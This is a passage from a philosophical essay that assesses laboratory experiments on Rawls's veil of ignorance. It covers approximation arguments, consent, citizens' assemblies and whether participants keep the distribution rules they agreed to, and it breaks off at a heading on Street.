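### Choosing for someone else

Rawls increasingly described the parties as trustees, and a trustee may feel less free to gamble with another person's prospects than with her own. Most participants in experiments choose for themselves. In a study by Olof Johansson-Stenman and others, cited by Hörisch, people chose societies for their imaginary grandchildren. Only 19 percent chose as the difference principle requires, so choosing for a descendant did not by itself produce much support for the principle.

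Removing the chooser's own stake has had different effects in different studies. In Aguiar and colleagues' study, detached observers proposed more equal distributions than people who had a stake but chose behind a veil. But in the study by Traub and others, umpires disliked inequality much less than people who chose for themselves. Yoram Amiel and others found that detached observers were more willing to accept redistribution from the poor to the rich than people who imagined being affected by it. Some of the disagreement may come from the tasks, since Aguiar and colleagues gave people arbitrary endowments that nobody had a claim to.

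None of these outsiders was quite a trustee, because a trustee looks after one person's interests, whereas an observer considers everyone's. Experimenters could test the difference by having each participant choose for one absent stranger who will be assigned a position at random. This would be inexpensive and bring participants closer to the role Rawls eventually gave the parties.

### What better design could change

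In one experiment, a researcher could withhold the odds, include opportunities as well as income, have people choose for a stranger, and give them more time. She could also use Hörisch's risk version to measure how much of a choice is insurance. But her participants would still know who they were, and they could still leave with their liberties intact.

Motives are harder to handle, because the best design depends on what the experimenter wants to find out. If she wants to check Rawls's reasoning about the parties, she should tell participants to think only of their own interests, or those of the stranger they represent, as Huang and colleagues did in the first stage of their experiments. If she wants to learn people's moral convictions, she should ask them what is fair and make sure they have nothing to gain from the answer. Frohlich and Oppenheimer asked participants for a principle of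 justice that would also determine their own pay, so a vote for the floor might express a moral conviction, a wish for insurance or both.

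## Whether approximate conditions pass on the authority of ideal ones

Frohlich and Oppenheimer concede that nobody can create the ideal conditions of impartiality, but they do not accept this as an objection to their experiments. They cite Plato, who thought it enough to show how a real state could come as close as possible to the ideal one. Their case depends on whether a choice made under nearly ideal conditions has any of the authority of a choice made under ideal ones.

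### The argument and its companion

Frohlich and Oppenheimer start from reasoning that they find in both Rawls and Harsanyi. A philosopher assumes that a principle is valid if people would unanimously accept it under ideal conditions of impartiality. He works out which principle they would accept, and concludes that it is valid. Frohlich and Oppenheimer keep his assumption but replace his working-out with an experiment:

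1. Any principle that people would unanimously accept under ideal conditions of impartiality is a valid principle of justice.
2. The laboratory approximates those conditions.
3. So any principle that people unanimously accept in the laboratory "has a claim" to be a valid principle of justice.

A companion argument is meant to rule principles out:

1. If a principle could not win substantial support under ideal conditions of impartiality, it is presumably not valid.
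2. The laboratory approximates those conditions.
3. So if a principle cannot win substantial support in the laboratory, it is presumably not valid.

The first argument supports the floor-constraint principle, and the second counts against the difference principle, which only one of 81 groups chose. Frohlich and Oppenheimer admit that both arguments have "big loopholes". Participants might overlook something that matters to justice, and a principle that does badly in one version of the experiment might do better in another.

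Taken literally, the first argument supports too many principles. Each of the four won unanimous support from at least one group, so each has a claim to be valid, including the difference principle, which the companion argument rejects. Frohlich and Oppenheimer must therefore be relying on how often groups chose a principle. That is a sensible way to weigh evidence, but the first premise is about unanimity, and 63 of 81 groups is only a majority.

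The conclusion also does not follow from the premises. The first premise concerns ideal conditions, which never hold, so it gives no authority to any actual choice. What people choose in a laboratory can matter only as a sign of what they would choose under ideal conditions, and the argument needs a further premise to connect the two.

### The missing premise

Approximate conditions might pass on the authority of ideal ones if small departures from the ideal produced only small changes in the choice. Mathematicians call such a relationship continuous, but many ordinary relationships are not continuous. In *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, Hammerton and Patra describe a saver whose government will add $1,000 to her retirement fund if she contributes at least $1,000 herself. If she can find only $900, she is close to the best contribution, but the government adds nothing.

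Choices between economic schemes can jump in the same way. Someone choosing among schemes A, B and C from the earlier example, with an equal chance of landing in each class, will pick A if she does not mind risk. As she becomes more cautious, she at first still picks A, then switches to B and eventually to C. A tiny increase in caution can change her choice if she is about to switch, while a much larger one may make no difference if she is not.

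Even if the laboratory is close to the ideal, Frohlich and Oppenheimer need to know that none of the remaining differences would make people switch principles. They try to address this by comparing their experiments with physicists' tests of a law of motion.

### Testing a law of motion without a vacuum

Physicists can test a law of motion for a vacuum without having a perfect vacuum. In a vacuum, a feather and a stone fall together. In air the feather falls much more slowly, but this does not refute the law, because physicists can use a theory of air resistance to calculate how much the air should slow each object, given its speed, shape and weight. They can also pump air out of a tube and watch the feather fall almost as fast as the stone.

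Frohlich and Oppenheimer want to test theories of justice in the same way. As experiments come closer to the ideal conditions, participants' choices should come closer to the theory's predictions, and if the choices do not, the theory deserves less weight. Frohlich and Oppenheimer say they are interested in "the physics of morals", whereas Rawls had hoped for a moral geometry.

Physicists can use a theory of air resistance to correct their results, but experimenters have no equivalent theory for departures from Rawls's ideal conditions. They would need to know which way each departure pushes people's choices, and how far. Low stakes probably make it more tempting to gamble on the highest average income. A conviction that nobody should go hungry inclines people towards a guaranteed minimum income. Hiding the odds might push people either way, depending on what odds they assume. These effects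 may not cancel out. Hörisch measured one of them by including a risk version of the experiment, but Frohlich and Oppenheimer's design had no such comparison.

The experimenters did try to bring the conditions closer to the ideal by making the worst outcomes more vivid. They said in advance that if higher stakes changed the choice, their experiments were probably not a good test of Rawls's and Harsanyi's theories. The floor-constraint principle remained the most popular, but all the variants involved small sums, so they came only slightly closer to ideal conditions. The experimenters never varied how much participants knew about themselves.

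Other evidence comes from conditions much further from the ideal. Allard and Cova used no veil and asked people to imagine a perfectly meritocratic society in which better-paid jobs took more effort and talent and contributed more. The minimum wage there was $1,000 a month, but basic needs cost $1,400. Between 58 and 66 percent of participants raised the minimum wage, and many of them chose $1,450, just enough to cover basic needs.

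This result helps Frohlich and Oppenheimer by suggesting that support for a minimum does not depend on the details of their procedure. But it also suggests that the veil may have little to do with that support. If a feather fell at the same speed however much air was in the tube, a physicist would suspect that something else, such as a thread, was controlling its fall. Participants may already believe in a guaranteed minimum when they arrive, as their first rankings also suggest. If so, the laboratory's resemblance to ideal conditions would give their choice little authority.

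### When getting closer makes things worse

The missing premise can also fail because the ideal conditions depend on one another. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a result of this kind, known as the theory of the second best, in which it may no longer be best to meet the other conditions for the best outcome if one of them cannot be met.

Hammerton and Patra adapt an example from the philosopher David Estlund, in which a patient needs one pill for a dangerous heart condition and another to relieve the first pill's side effects. Suppose the patient's health score is 10*a* − (*a* − *b*)², where *a* is her dose of the heart pill, *b* is her dose of the other, and neither dose can exceed 10.

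| Heart pill (*a*) | Side-effect pill (*b*) | Health score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 |
| 0 | 10 | −100 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ideal is a full dose of both pills. But if the pharmacy has only 4 units of the heart pill, she should reduce the other to 4 units as well. If it has none, taking the full dose of the other pill is much worse for her than taking neither.

Estlund uses the term "fallacy of approximation" for the inference that a situation with more of an ideal's valuable features must be better than one with fewer. He gives a political example in *Utopophobia* (2014). Letting victims of injustice claim compensation may encourage people to think selfishly, so a society of highly impartial people might be better off without some forms of compensation. But abolishing those forms while people are still far from impartial could be a disaster.

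Two conditions of the original position, self-interest and the veil of ignorance, depend on each other, because the veil turns the parties' self-interest into concern for every position. Suppose Ana and Ben play Hörisch's game, in which Ana has €12 and Ben receives half of whatever she gives up. If Ana is self-interested, very cautious and behind the veil, she will choose to give up €8, so that each role gets €4. Now suppose she is neither self-interested nor behind the veil. She knows the money is hers, but she is fond of Ben and gives up €2, so he receives €1. If she becomes as self-interested as Rawls's parties but still knows her role, the situation meets one more of Rawls's conditions, but Ben gets nothing.

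An experimenter could make this mistake by telling participants to think only of their own interests. The instruction makes them more like Rawls's parties, but if they can guess anything about how they will do, it also removes the concern for others that might have kept them from using that guess to their own advantage.

Requiring unanimity may cause a similar problem. Rawls's parties all reason alike, so the requirement is harmless among them, but among five students it gives each a veto, which a stubborn one can use to get her way. Requiring unanimity could therefore make the result less impartial than a majority vote would, even though it makes the procedure look more like Rawls's.

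Estlund (2006), in *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation*, makes a related argument about political debate. In an ideal discussion, everyone has an equal say and nobody uses power to influence the result. But when one side in a real dispute does use power, Estlund thinks its opponents need not stick to calm reasoning, because doing so might let power decide the matter. Disruptive protest may then serve the purposes of the ideal better than behaviour that resembles ideal discussion.

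None of this shows that approximation always fails. Hammerton and Patra complain that philosophers often overstate Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem, which does not say that the second-best option must differ from the ideal in every respect. Nor does the theorem apply when each condition contributes separately. For example, someone with a sprained ankle and dry eyes should still use the ankle rub when the eye drops run out. Hammerton and Patra also defend approximation as a way of reaching conclusions that are likely but not certain, which fits Frohlich and Oppenheimer's cautious phrase "has a claim". But Frohlich and Oppenheimer would still need reason to think that their conditions contribute separately, and at least two of them, self-interest and the veil, do not.

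### Three checks on the results

Frohlich and Oppenheimer also tested three explanations for the choices other than impartial reasoning. They accepted that the choices would lose their ethical significance if any such explanation were correct.

If the participants all shared the same values, their agreement might reflect only those values. Frohlich and Oppenheimer compared the Polish students with the North Americans and found many statistically significant differences. The Polish students were two years older on average, paid for university differently and had different reasons for taking part. They were also more likely to think that lifetime income depends on luck. Frohlich and Oppenheimer concluded that the participants were varied enough, though they had no measure of whether the participants represented "a broad slice of humanity". The comparison cannot show what people outside universities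 would choose, because everyone in it was a university student.

**Did background predict what groups chose?** If it did, participants' knowledge of who they were had probably influenced the result. There was some reason to worry. One participant questioned a proposal by mentioning plans to make "a hell of a lot of money" later in life. Under the basic conditions, and leaving aside the one group that chose the difference principle, the choices were:

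| Principle | Polish groups | North American groups |
|---|---|---|
| Floor constraint | 9 | 14 |
| Range constraint | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0 |

The difference between the sites was not statistically significant, and a model based on participants' backgrounds did not predict the groups' choices. But the comparison included too few groups to rule out a real difference. All three exceptions were Polish groups. If exceptions fell at random among the 26 groups, all three would be Polish only about 8 percent of the time.

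If the groups' choices did not reflect what their members wanted, the procedure might have pushed them towards the floor. Frohlich and Oppenheimer compared each group's choice with the scores its members had given the principles before the discussion. Members of groups that chose the average principle had given it a mean score of 22.3, while members of groups that chose a floor had given it 16.3. A model based on scores for the average and floor principles predicted the groups' choices far better than chance.

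The pattern was different for the less popular principles. Members of groups that chose the range constraint had given it a mean score of 13.3, compared with 20.2 for the floor constraint. The five participants who settled on the difference principle had given it 10, compared with 26 for the floor constraint. Either the discussion changed their minds or some of them gave in to other members.

The second and third checks are not easy to reconcile. Frohlich and Oppenheimer treat it as reassuring that background and various attitudes did not predict which principle participants chose. They also treat it as reassuring that general support for redistribution did predict the choice, though only weakly, because this shows that the choices reflected people's preferences. But support for redistribution might be a bias that participants brought with them or a considered judgment about justice, and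 we cannot tell which from the statistics.

The same attitude was a much better predictor of how high groups set their floors. Frohlich and Oppenheimer attribute this to bargaining and do not think it undermines the choice of principle. But they had said that if different types of people chose different principles, this would count against any claim to universal validity. The same people settled both the principle and the floor in the same discussion, so it is hard to see why the test should apply only to the principle.

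None of the checks can detect a bias that everyone shares, just as comparing a shop's scales with one another will not reveal that they all read ten grams too heavy. Every participant knew who she was and none had much money at stake, and either condition could have biased them all in the same way. Passing the checks makes some alternative explanations less likely, but it does not show that the laboratory conditions were close enough to the ideal ones.

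### Which ideal to approximate

Frohlich and Oppenheimer invited critics to ask whether they had identified the right conditions of impartiality and whether the laboratory approximated them. The philosopher Harry Brighouse (1994), reviewing *Choosing Justice* in *Economics and Philosophy*, cited both *A Theory of Justice* and Rawls's essays of the 1980s. In those essays, the original position represents citizens as free and equal, which requires more than ignorance of one's future income. A group could divide money with perfect impartiality without considering what free and equal citizens need to live under the same laws.

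Allard and Cova also point out that the veil is only one of several "impartiality devices". Another is Adam Smith's impartial spectator, who knows every detail of a situation and cares equally about everyone in it. If such devices were perfect guides to moral principles, they should all lead to the same ones. But in Aguiar and colleagues' experiment, outsiders with nothing to gain proposed more equal shares than people choosing behind a veil. Allard and Cova add that people had no marked preference when Bruner and Lindauer asked them which of the two devices a society should use to choose its principles.

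Better experiments would not resolve this disagreement. Smith's spectator knows every detail of people's situations, while Rawls's parties do not even know their own. Making the veil thicker brings an experiment closer to Rawls's ideal and further from Smith's, so the experimenter first needs a reason to prefer Rawls's.

### Accepting and rejecting principles

The argument for rejection is the stronger of the two because it requires less accuracy from the experiments. Laboratory choices support the floor-constraint principle only if they show which principle would win under ideal conditions, perhaps against a close rival. A principle's lack of support in the laboratory counts against it as long as any principle that everyone would accept under ideal conditions would win at least some support there.

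Participants did not consider the difference principle even a good second choice. In groups that chose a floor constraint, members had given the difference principle the lowest mean score of the four principles, 7.9.

Low support for the difference principle in the laboratory is poor evidence that people in the original position would reject it, because the experiments leave out much of what Rawls relies on, including unknown odds, a lifetime at stake and outcomes that nobody could accept. Leaving these out probably reduces support for the difference principle, though restoring them might lead people to choose a higher guaranteed minimum income instead.

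The experimental conditions favoured the average principle, because small stakes made it safer to gamble and the practice tables made helping the poorest look expensive. Even so, only 10 of the 81 groups chose it. This is stronger evidence against the principle than a rejection under unfavourable conditions would be, but ten groups may be enough to count as substantial support.

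## What participants agree to and whether they keep to it

Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts does not apply to Frohlich and Oppenheimer's participants, who made an actual agreement. But an agreement binds people only to the terms they accepted.

### The terms of a laboratory agreement

The philosopher A. John Simmons thinks a state has authority over people only if they have actually consented to it. In 1976 he defined consenting as giving someone else a special right to act where normally only the consenter is free to act, a definition quoted in *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*. A patient who consents to an operation, for example, gives her surgeon a right to cut her that nobody else has. According to Morris (1995), in *Review of A. John Simmons, On the Edge of Anarchy*, Simmons also requires the consent to be voluntary, intentional and informed.

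The laboratory agreement does well by these standards, and few citizens have agreed to their country's tax laws under conditions as good. Participants had passed a test on the principles and voted in secret, and the experimenters would have paid them even if they had refused to agree.

The participants intended to agree to very little. Five students chose a rule for one small payment in one session. One student asked whether they were talking about their own money or about a society. That student thought they were deciding for themselves, and that the experimenters could "do the generalizations afterward". Another reasoned that "what's best for society, we'd better figure, is best for us". Frohlich and Oppenheimer report that most groups talked about society and annual incomes, though many kept returning to the dollars on offer.

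Participants who discuss how society should be arranged do not commit themselves to supporting any policy for it. Suppose a student argues passionately for an income floor of $10,000, and a month later votes for a party that wants to abolish income support. She may be inconsistent, but she has not broken her agreement, because it ended when the experimenter paid her.

### Binding a few or speaking for many

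As an actual agreement, the group's choice binds only five people and concerns only a few dollars. If the experimenter presents it as a verdict on how a society should distribute income, she applies it to millions of people who never agreed to it. She can say that they would have agreed if they had taken part, but then she is relying on a hypothetical agreement again.

Suppose the forty households in a building must share the cost of a new roof. Five of them meet before anyone has measured the flats, and agree that each household should pay according to its floor area. Their agreement does not bind the other 35. If the five say that their neighbours would have agreed in the same circumstances, a woman with a large flat can answer that she didn't agree. She may still have good reason to pay by floor area, because the rule may be fair and the five may be able to explain why, but that explanation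 does not depend on their having voted for the rule.

The five have at least shown that people like them find the rule acceptable, which may matter to the woman with the large flat. But how much she can learn from this depends on how well the five represent everyone else, not on whether they committed themselves to the rule.

### Widening the agreement

The experimenter might try to escape the dilemma by recruiting more people. Frohlich and Oppenheimer ask whether welfare recipients, the working poor or successful entrepreneurs would choose as their students did, and they call for wider samples. A representative sample would give a better idea of what a whole population would accept, but its members could not accept anything on the population's behalf.

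Citizens' assemblies look more promising because some have an official role. They are a type of mini-public, a body in which randomly selected citizens discuss a public question and reach a conclusion. A government could ask such an assembly to choose a principle of distribution behind a veil and promise to follow that principle.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving mini-publics this kind of power. In *The Democratic Case for Political Uses of Mini-Publics*, she connects democratic legitimacy with citizens' ability to endorse the laws they live under as their own. *Empowered Mini-Publics* (Lee, 2024) describes her as viewing an assembly with binding powers as an undemocratic "shortcut", because everyone outside it has to defer to people they did not choose. *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020) also criticizes the idea that assembly members are "citizen-representatives",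 and compares it with the populist idea that a leader embodies the people.

Her objection is stronger for an assembly behind a veil. Ordinary assembly members may change their minds as they learn more and end up disagreeing with the public they came from. Members behind a veil would also have set aside facts about their own positions, while everyone outside still knows theirs. A taxpayer who hears only that the assembly chose a floor has no more reason than the woman with the large flat to regard the floor as her own choice.

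Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, replies that full endorsement by everyone is unattainable if it means anything like complete consensus. He argues that people can reasonably take others' conclusions into account in many ways without deferring to them blindly. A voter might follow an assembly's advice because its members heard from both sides and had nothing to gain, much as she might follow a friend's advice about a mortgage. This is a fair defence of listening to assemblies, but the voter's reasons are reasons to trust the assembly's judgment, and she would have the same ones if it had only published a recommendation.

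It is also unclear how much an assembly helps persuade people who dislike its decision. Germann (2022), in *Scaling up*, notes that few studies have tested whether mini-publics make decisions seem more legitimate to the wider public, and that the results of those studies are inconsistent. Even consistent results would show only what people regard as legitimate.

An assembly could bind outsiders if they authorized it in advance. Simmons notes that John Locke counted authorizing someone else's actions as a form of consent, alongside promises and written contracts. If all forty households agree to let five residents settle the roof question, they have to accept the answer. But if thirty households vote for this and ten vote against, the ten haven't authorized the five residents to decide for them.

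Simmons accepts the consequences of this strict view. He defends an actual-consent theory of political obligation and state legitimacy in *Consent Theory for Libertarians* (Simmons, 2005). According to Morris, Simmons's principles suggest that most existing states are illegitimate and that few citizens are obligated to them. Someone who finds this too extreme can say that a fair democratic vote binds the minority as well. The assembly would then get its authority from the vote that set it up and have the same authority if it met without a veil.

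Finally, everyone affected could take part. Frohlich and Oppenheimer suspect that groups much larger than five would find it harder to agree unanimously, and a country has millions of people. The veil is an even greater problem, because adults already know roughly how rich they are. An experimenter can keep a participant from knowing her income class because the experimenter has not assigned it yet. Adults could instead choose rules for the distant future, such as inheritance taxes that start in a hundred years, since nobody can tell whose descendants will be rich then. But everyone who agreed to the rules would be dead by that time, so the rules would apply only to people who had not agreed to them.

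### Working under the chosen rule

Experiments can still test whether people stand by a rule they agreed to once they know what it costs them. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people are entitled to what they earn, and that redistributing it to fit a pattern violates their rights. If participants come to think the same way about their own earnings, they might stop supporting an income floor once the veil is lifted.

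Frohlich and Oppenheimer tested this at the University of Maryland with 28 groups. Eighteen groups chose their own principle, five of them by majority vote and the rest unanimously. The experimenters imposed a floor constraint on the other ten without discussion. Before the choice, participants knew only that their income would depend on how well they did an unspecified task.

Participants corrected the spelling in passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, whose prose is hard to read. Each passage contained about 20 mistakes. Participants earned 25 cents for each of the first four corrections, $1.50 for each of the next five, and $3 for each one after that. The experimenters converted these earnings into yearly salaries, so that 25 cents counted as $2,080 a year. They then taxed everyone above the floor in proportion to earnings and used the money to bring the others up to it. Participants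 did this three times.

The floor gave the slowest workers a reason to stop trying. A floor of $10,000 was worth about $1.20 a round. Someone who corrected four mistakes earned only $1, so the floor raised her pay to about $1.20, the same amount that someone who corrected none received.

Support for the floor hardly changed. Of 105 participants in groups with a floor constraint, 68 ranked it first before they started work and 66 at the end. Satisfaction with it was also steady. Among the 101 participants with sufficiently complete records, 58 never changed their answer, 21 ended up more satisfied and 18 less satisfied. At the end, participants who paid for the floor were at least as satisfied with it as those who received the money.

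Participants who had chosen the principle were more satisfied at first than those who had it imposed on them, with average scores of 3.94 and 3.33. By the end the scores were 3.90 and 3.60, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Frohlich and Oppenheimer think the participants who had no say came to favor the principle through experience. But the first score for the imposed groups comes from 15 people and the last from 42, so the rise may only reflect which people the experimenters asked.

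Productivity rose most among people who received transfers under a rule they had chosen. The table shows the average number of corrections per round, with participants grouped by whether they paid or received more over the whole experiment.

| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients, rule chosen | 3.66 | 5.42 |
| Recipients, rule imposed | 3.20 | 3.05 |
| Taxpayers, rule chosen | 7.51 | 8.32 |
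| Taxpayers, rule imposed | 7.52 | 8.17 |

Frohlich and Oppenheimer suggest that the recipients worked harder because they felt the contract was their own. They admit, however, that their design cannot separate the effect of choosing from that of discussing, since the groups with an imposed rule did neither. They doubt that discussion alone explains the result, because it should have made a difference from the first round and did not. This is not conclusive, since goodwill towards the group might matter only after people find out that the others are supporting them. The samples were also small, with 38 recipients in the groups that chose and 21 in the others, and whether a participant counted as a recipient depended partly on how many mistakes she corrected.

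Another comparison suggests that agreeing with the principle mattered, as well as voting for it. Participants who ranked their group's principle first, whether or not the group had chosen it, increased their corrections from 5.42 to 6.92. Among those who preferred another principle, corrections fell from 5.24 to 5.03.

None of these participants could break the rule, because the experimenters took the tax before paying them. They could only complain or work less. To test whether participants keep to a rule they agreed to, experimenters would have to let them break it.

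### Agreements that participants could break

Faillo, Ottone and Sacconi, in *The social contract in the lab*, gave 332 students in Milan and Trento that chance. Groups of four had 60 tokens to divide, worth 50 euro cents each. Three members could each take 15, 18 or 20 tokens, and the fourth got whatever was left. In most sessions, the groups first voted on a rule without knowing who would be the fourth member. The rule was not binding, but a group that could not agree on one within ten votes received only the €3 show-up fee.

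All 69 groups that voted reached agreement, and 63 of them chose 15 tokens each. The threat of going home with €3 put much more pressure on them to agree than the random payout put on Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups, but it gave them no reason to prefer equal shares.

Then the members learned their roles, and each of the three could gain €2.50 by taking 20 tokens instead of 15. In groups that had never voted, about 74 percent took 20 and fewer than 5 percent took 15. In groups that had voted and stayed together, 37 percent took 20 and 46 percent took 15. About half of the people who could break their agreement kept it, even though they were anonymous and faced no punishment.

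Faillo and colleagues explain this with a model of someone who cares about money but also wants to do her part if others do theirs. For two people, it can be written as

V = U + λ(1 + *f*₁)(1 + *f*₂).

Here V is how good the result is for her overall, U is the value of her money, and λ is how much she cares about keeping to the agreed principle. The term *f*₁ measures how far she keeps to it, from −1 (not at all) to 0 (fully), and *f*₂ measures how far she expects the other person to keep to it. Suppose λ is worth €4 to her and breaking the agreement completely would gain her €2.50. If she expects the other person to comply fully, complying is worth the full €4, so she complies. If she expects him to go only halfway, *f*₂ is −0.5 and complying is worth €2, which is less than €2.50, so she breaks the agreement.

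The results fit this model. Participants who expected the others to comply were much more likely to comply themselves, and the agreement had no further effect once the analysis accounted for these expectations. The experimenters asked about expectations only after participants had chosen, so some participants may have given answers that excused their choice, but a statistical test found no sign of this.

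In other sessions, Faillo and colleagues moved one of the three active members to a different group after the vote. Compliance fell to 39 percent when the others did not know which rule the newcomer's old group had chosen, and to 44 percent when they did. They conclude that people keep a rule because they agreed on it with each other, and that having agreed to the same rule elsewhere is not enough. The fall in compliance could be due to chance, but participants in the mixed groups also expected less compliance from one another. If the conclusion is right, there is less reason to expect a laboratory agreement to influence behavior outside the laboratory, since its influence weakened even among people who had made identical agreements in separate groups.

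Some of the same researchers ran a similar experiment at the University of Granada in which participants had to earn the money (Degli Antoni, Faillo and colleagues, *Liberal egalitarian justice in the distribution of a common output*, 2022). Students worked in pairs, turning words into numbers. One member of each pair, picked at random, had ten minutes and the other had six. Before they knew who would get more time, most pairs had to agree on one of five rules for sharing their joint earnings. Afterwards each student could claim any share, and the computer carried out one of the two claims at random.

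More than half of the pairs chose a rule that corrects for the extra time. Each person keeps what she produced in her first six minutes, and the two share equally whatever the luckier one produced in the last four. An earlier version of the study, *Distributive Justice with Production and the Social Contract* (Degli Antoni, Faillo and colleagues, 2016), gives an example in which both people encode 40 words in the first six minutes and one encodes another 20 in the last four. The rule gives each person the value of 50 words. If they each kept what they had produced, they would get the value of 60 and 40 words.

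Overall, 60 percent of participants claimed what their agreed rule gave them. Participants who had discussed the rule in an anonymous chat kept to it much more often (54 of 76) than those who had only exchanged offers on a screen (39 of 80). Those who had chatted were also more likely to expect each other to comply, which accounts for the difference.

Of the 90 people who had agreed to correct for the extra time, 35 broke the agreement, but only four of them took everything. Thirteen kept what they had made and nine split the money equally. Either choice could reflect an honest change of mind about what is fair. But keeping what one has made favours the person who had ten minutes, and an equal split favours whoever worked more slowly, so either could also be a way of taking more while appearing fair.

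### Imagining a veil without agreeing

If a veil makes people fairer by getting them to think impartially, it should have some effect even when they think alone. Marcon, Francés-Gómez and Faillo tested this with the same kind of task in *Does impartial reasoning matter in economic decisions?* (2020). Eighty students did the work and then claimed a share of the pair's earnings. Another 80 first spent two minutes deciding what share they should claim, before they knew whether they would have six minutes or ten. They made no agreement with anyone and could change their minds later.

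| Average share claimed after the work | Six minutes | Ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No veil | 74.5% | 77.5% |
| Veil | 74.0% | 85.8% |

Thinking behind the veil did not make the students less greedy, and those given ten minutes to do it claimed more than those who had never done the exercise. Marcon and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that private reflection gives people too little motive to be fair, whereas an actual agreement seems to give them a new reason to be. They also wonder whether the students treated the experiment as a gamble, like buying a lottery ticket.

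A simpler explanation is that the veil hid the wrong fact. Students did not know how much time they would have, but each still named a share for herself. A selfish student would want to claim everything whether she had six minutes or ten, so not knowing gave her no reason to be fair. Students' claims behind the veil were already selfish, averaging about three-quarters of the money. In the other two experiments, people had to settle on a rule that would treat both sides alike. The comparison with Marcon and colleagues' study therefore does not prove that the agreement made the difference.

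### Stability and the strains of commitment

Rawls wants a conception of justice to be stable, meaning that people who grow up under institutions that follow it acquire a sense of justice strong enough to overcome the temptation to cheat. He thinks they acquire it partly out of reciprocity, as they see that the institutions are just and that others are doing their part. *Contractarian Compliance and the 'Sense of Justice'* (Sacconi, Faillo and Ottone, 2011) bases its account of why people keep agreements on this idea.

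Rawls's parties may not make agreements they expect to break, so they also have to consider how hard a principle would be to honour in the worst position it might put them in. Rawls calls this difficulty the strains of commitment. He thinks it counts heavily against the principle of utility, under which people with the least might have to accept even less because others would gain more.

The experiments give some support to the psychology behind this. People who have agreed on a rule often keep it even when doing so leaves them worse off, and more readily when they trust others to keep it too. The high rate of cheating does not refute Rawls, because he expected even a just society to need some enforcement, so that people willing to do their part can be sure that others will do theirs.

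The experiments provide much less evidence about the strains of commitment, because losing €2.50 or part of an afternoon's pay is nothing like spending a lifetime at the bottom of society. Frohlich and Oppenheimer also assigned groups to work under the floor-constraint principle but not under its rivals, so the finding that people were content with a floor cannot show that it is more stable than the principles Rawls and Harsanyi defended. The parties in the original position would need that comparison.

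Even strong evidence of stability would not show that a principle is just. Rawls treats stability as a further test for a principle that already has other support. A principle that people could not live by would be seriously defective, but people can also live by bad principles. In Faillo and colleagues' experiment, two groups agreed that the three active members would take 20 tokens each and leave the fourth with nothing. An active member who took 20 tokens, the maximum, was keeping the agreement. The model of why people comply would apply equally to this rule and to equal shares, since it depends on what people agreed to and what they expect of each other.

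Dworkin asked why someone should accept a principle once she knows her position. The taxpayers in Maryland who still supported the floor after paying for it come closest to answering him, because they knew their positions. But they had also seen what the rule cost and what it did for others, and many participants who had never agreed to the floor supported it too.

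## Whether the choices make a principle just or only give evidence for it

A laboratory agreement binds only the people who made it. For a taxpayer who took no part, the participants' choice of a principle matters only if one of two claims is true:

- **The constitutive claim:** a principle that participants choose under the right conditions is just, and it is just because they chose it.
- **The evidential claim:** a principle that participants choose under the right conditions is more likely to be just than it seemed before they chose it, but something other than their choice makes it just.

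The difference is hard to see while every experiment has the same result.

### Two sound experiments with different results

Suppose participants in one laboratory choose the average principle, participants in another choose a floor constraint with a floor of $10,000, and neither research team made a mistake. In the earlier example of three economic schemes, the average principle selects A and the floor constraint rules it out. If the constitutive claim is true, both principles are just, so justice both requires a society to adopt A and forbids it from doing so. If the evidential claim is true, at least one experiment is misleading, and the researchers can try to find out which.

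Each of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's four principles was chosen by at least one group. In *The varieties of impartiality, or, would an egalitarian endorse the veil?*, Bruner and Lindauer (2020) consider it a fairly robust finding that the exact circumstances of choice affect which arrangements participants endorse.

If the just principle is the one most groups choose, as a defender of the constitutive claim might say, then justice depends on which groups the experimenters happened to recruit and when they stopped. Fifty more sessions in a town that preferred the average principle might change what is just, even though no one's needs or work had changed.

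The constitutive claim also implies that participants cannot make a mistake as long as the conditions are right. Yet a student who wonders whether a family could really live on $10,000 seems to be asking whether the group is about to make one. Rawls did not think justice worked as the claim implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Political Philosophy* (2024) quotes him as saying that anyone who understands objectivity never supposes that "a group's thinking it so, makes it so".

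### One justice for each community

The defender can reply that choosing a principle is different from thinking it just. Ben owns the leftover cherry because he won the toss, whatever anyone thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar comparison with traffic law. Many drivers accept that a speed limit gives them a reason to slow down not only because the speed is sensible but also because of who set the limit. Neighboring towns that set limits of 30 and 40 do not contradict each other.

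Principles of justice might also vary from place to place, so that the principle students chose in Maryland is just there and the different one students chose in Warsaw is just there. This would remove the contradiction between the two cities, but not the contradictions between groups in the same city. To remove those, someone who holds that the choices make a principle just would have to say that each group of five has its own principle of justice, which applies only to the few dollars the group was dividing.

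A town council can set a speed limit because the town's residents, or at least a law, gave it that job. Nobody gave five students the job of deciding what is just in Maryland. If the state legislature appointed them, their choice might become law, but a resident could still ask whether the law was just. On the relativized view, the answer would automatically be yes, and she could never be right that her own community had chosen badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that constructivists do not take the comparison with law this far, because they do not think reasons of justice depend so heavily on what anyone has actually enacted.

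### An ideal procedure that people reveal

A more plausible version of the constitutive claim applies only to the ideal procedure. On this version, a principle is just because the parties in the original position would choose it, and the choices of participants in experiments only help to show what the parties would choose.

Rawls says that a political constructivist regards a judgment as correct because it comes from the right procedure, "when correctly formulated and correctly followed". A rational intuitionist instead trusts a procedure because it usually leads to judgments that are correct for other reasons. Even on the constructivist view, participants in a laboratory can be wrong about the result of Rawls's procedure, because they can fail to follow it correctly.

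This version treats laboratory choices as evidence, just as the evidential claim does. If two experiments give conflicting results, at least one result is misleading about what the parties would choose. An intuitionist and a constructivist could run the same experiment, worry about the same mistakes and give the result the same weight, and they would disagree only about what it is evidence of. Both would need a reason to think that people choose similarly under laboratory and ideal conditions, and the argument from approximation does not provide one.

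### Street and the standpoint of the person judging

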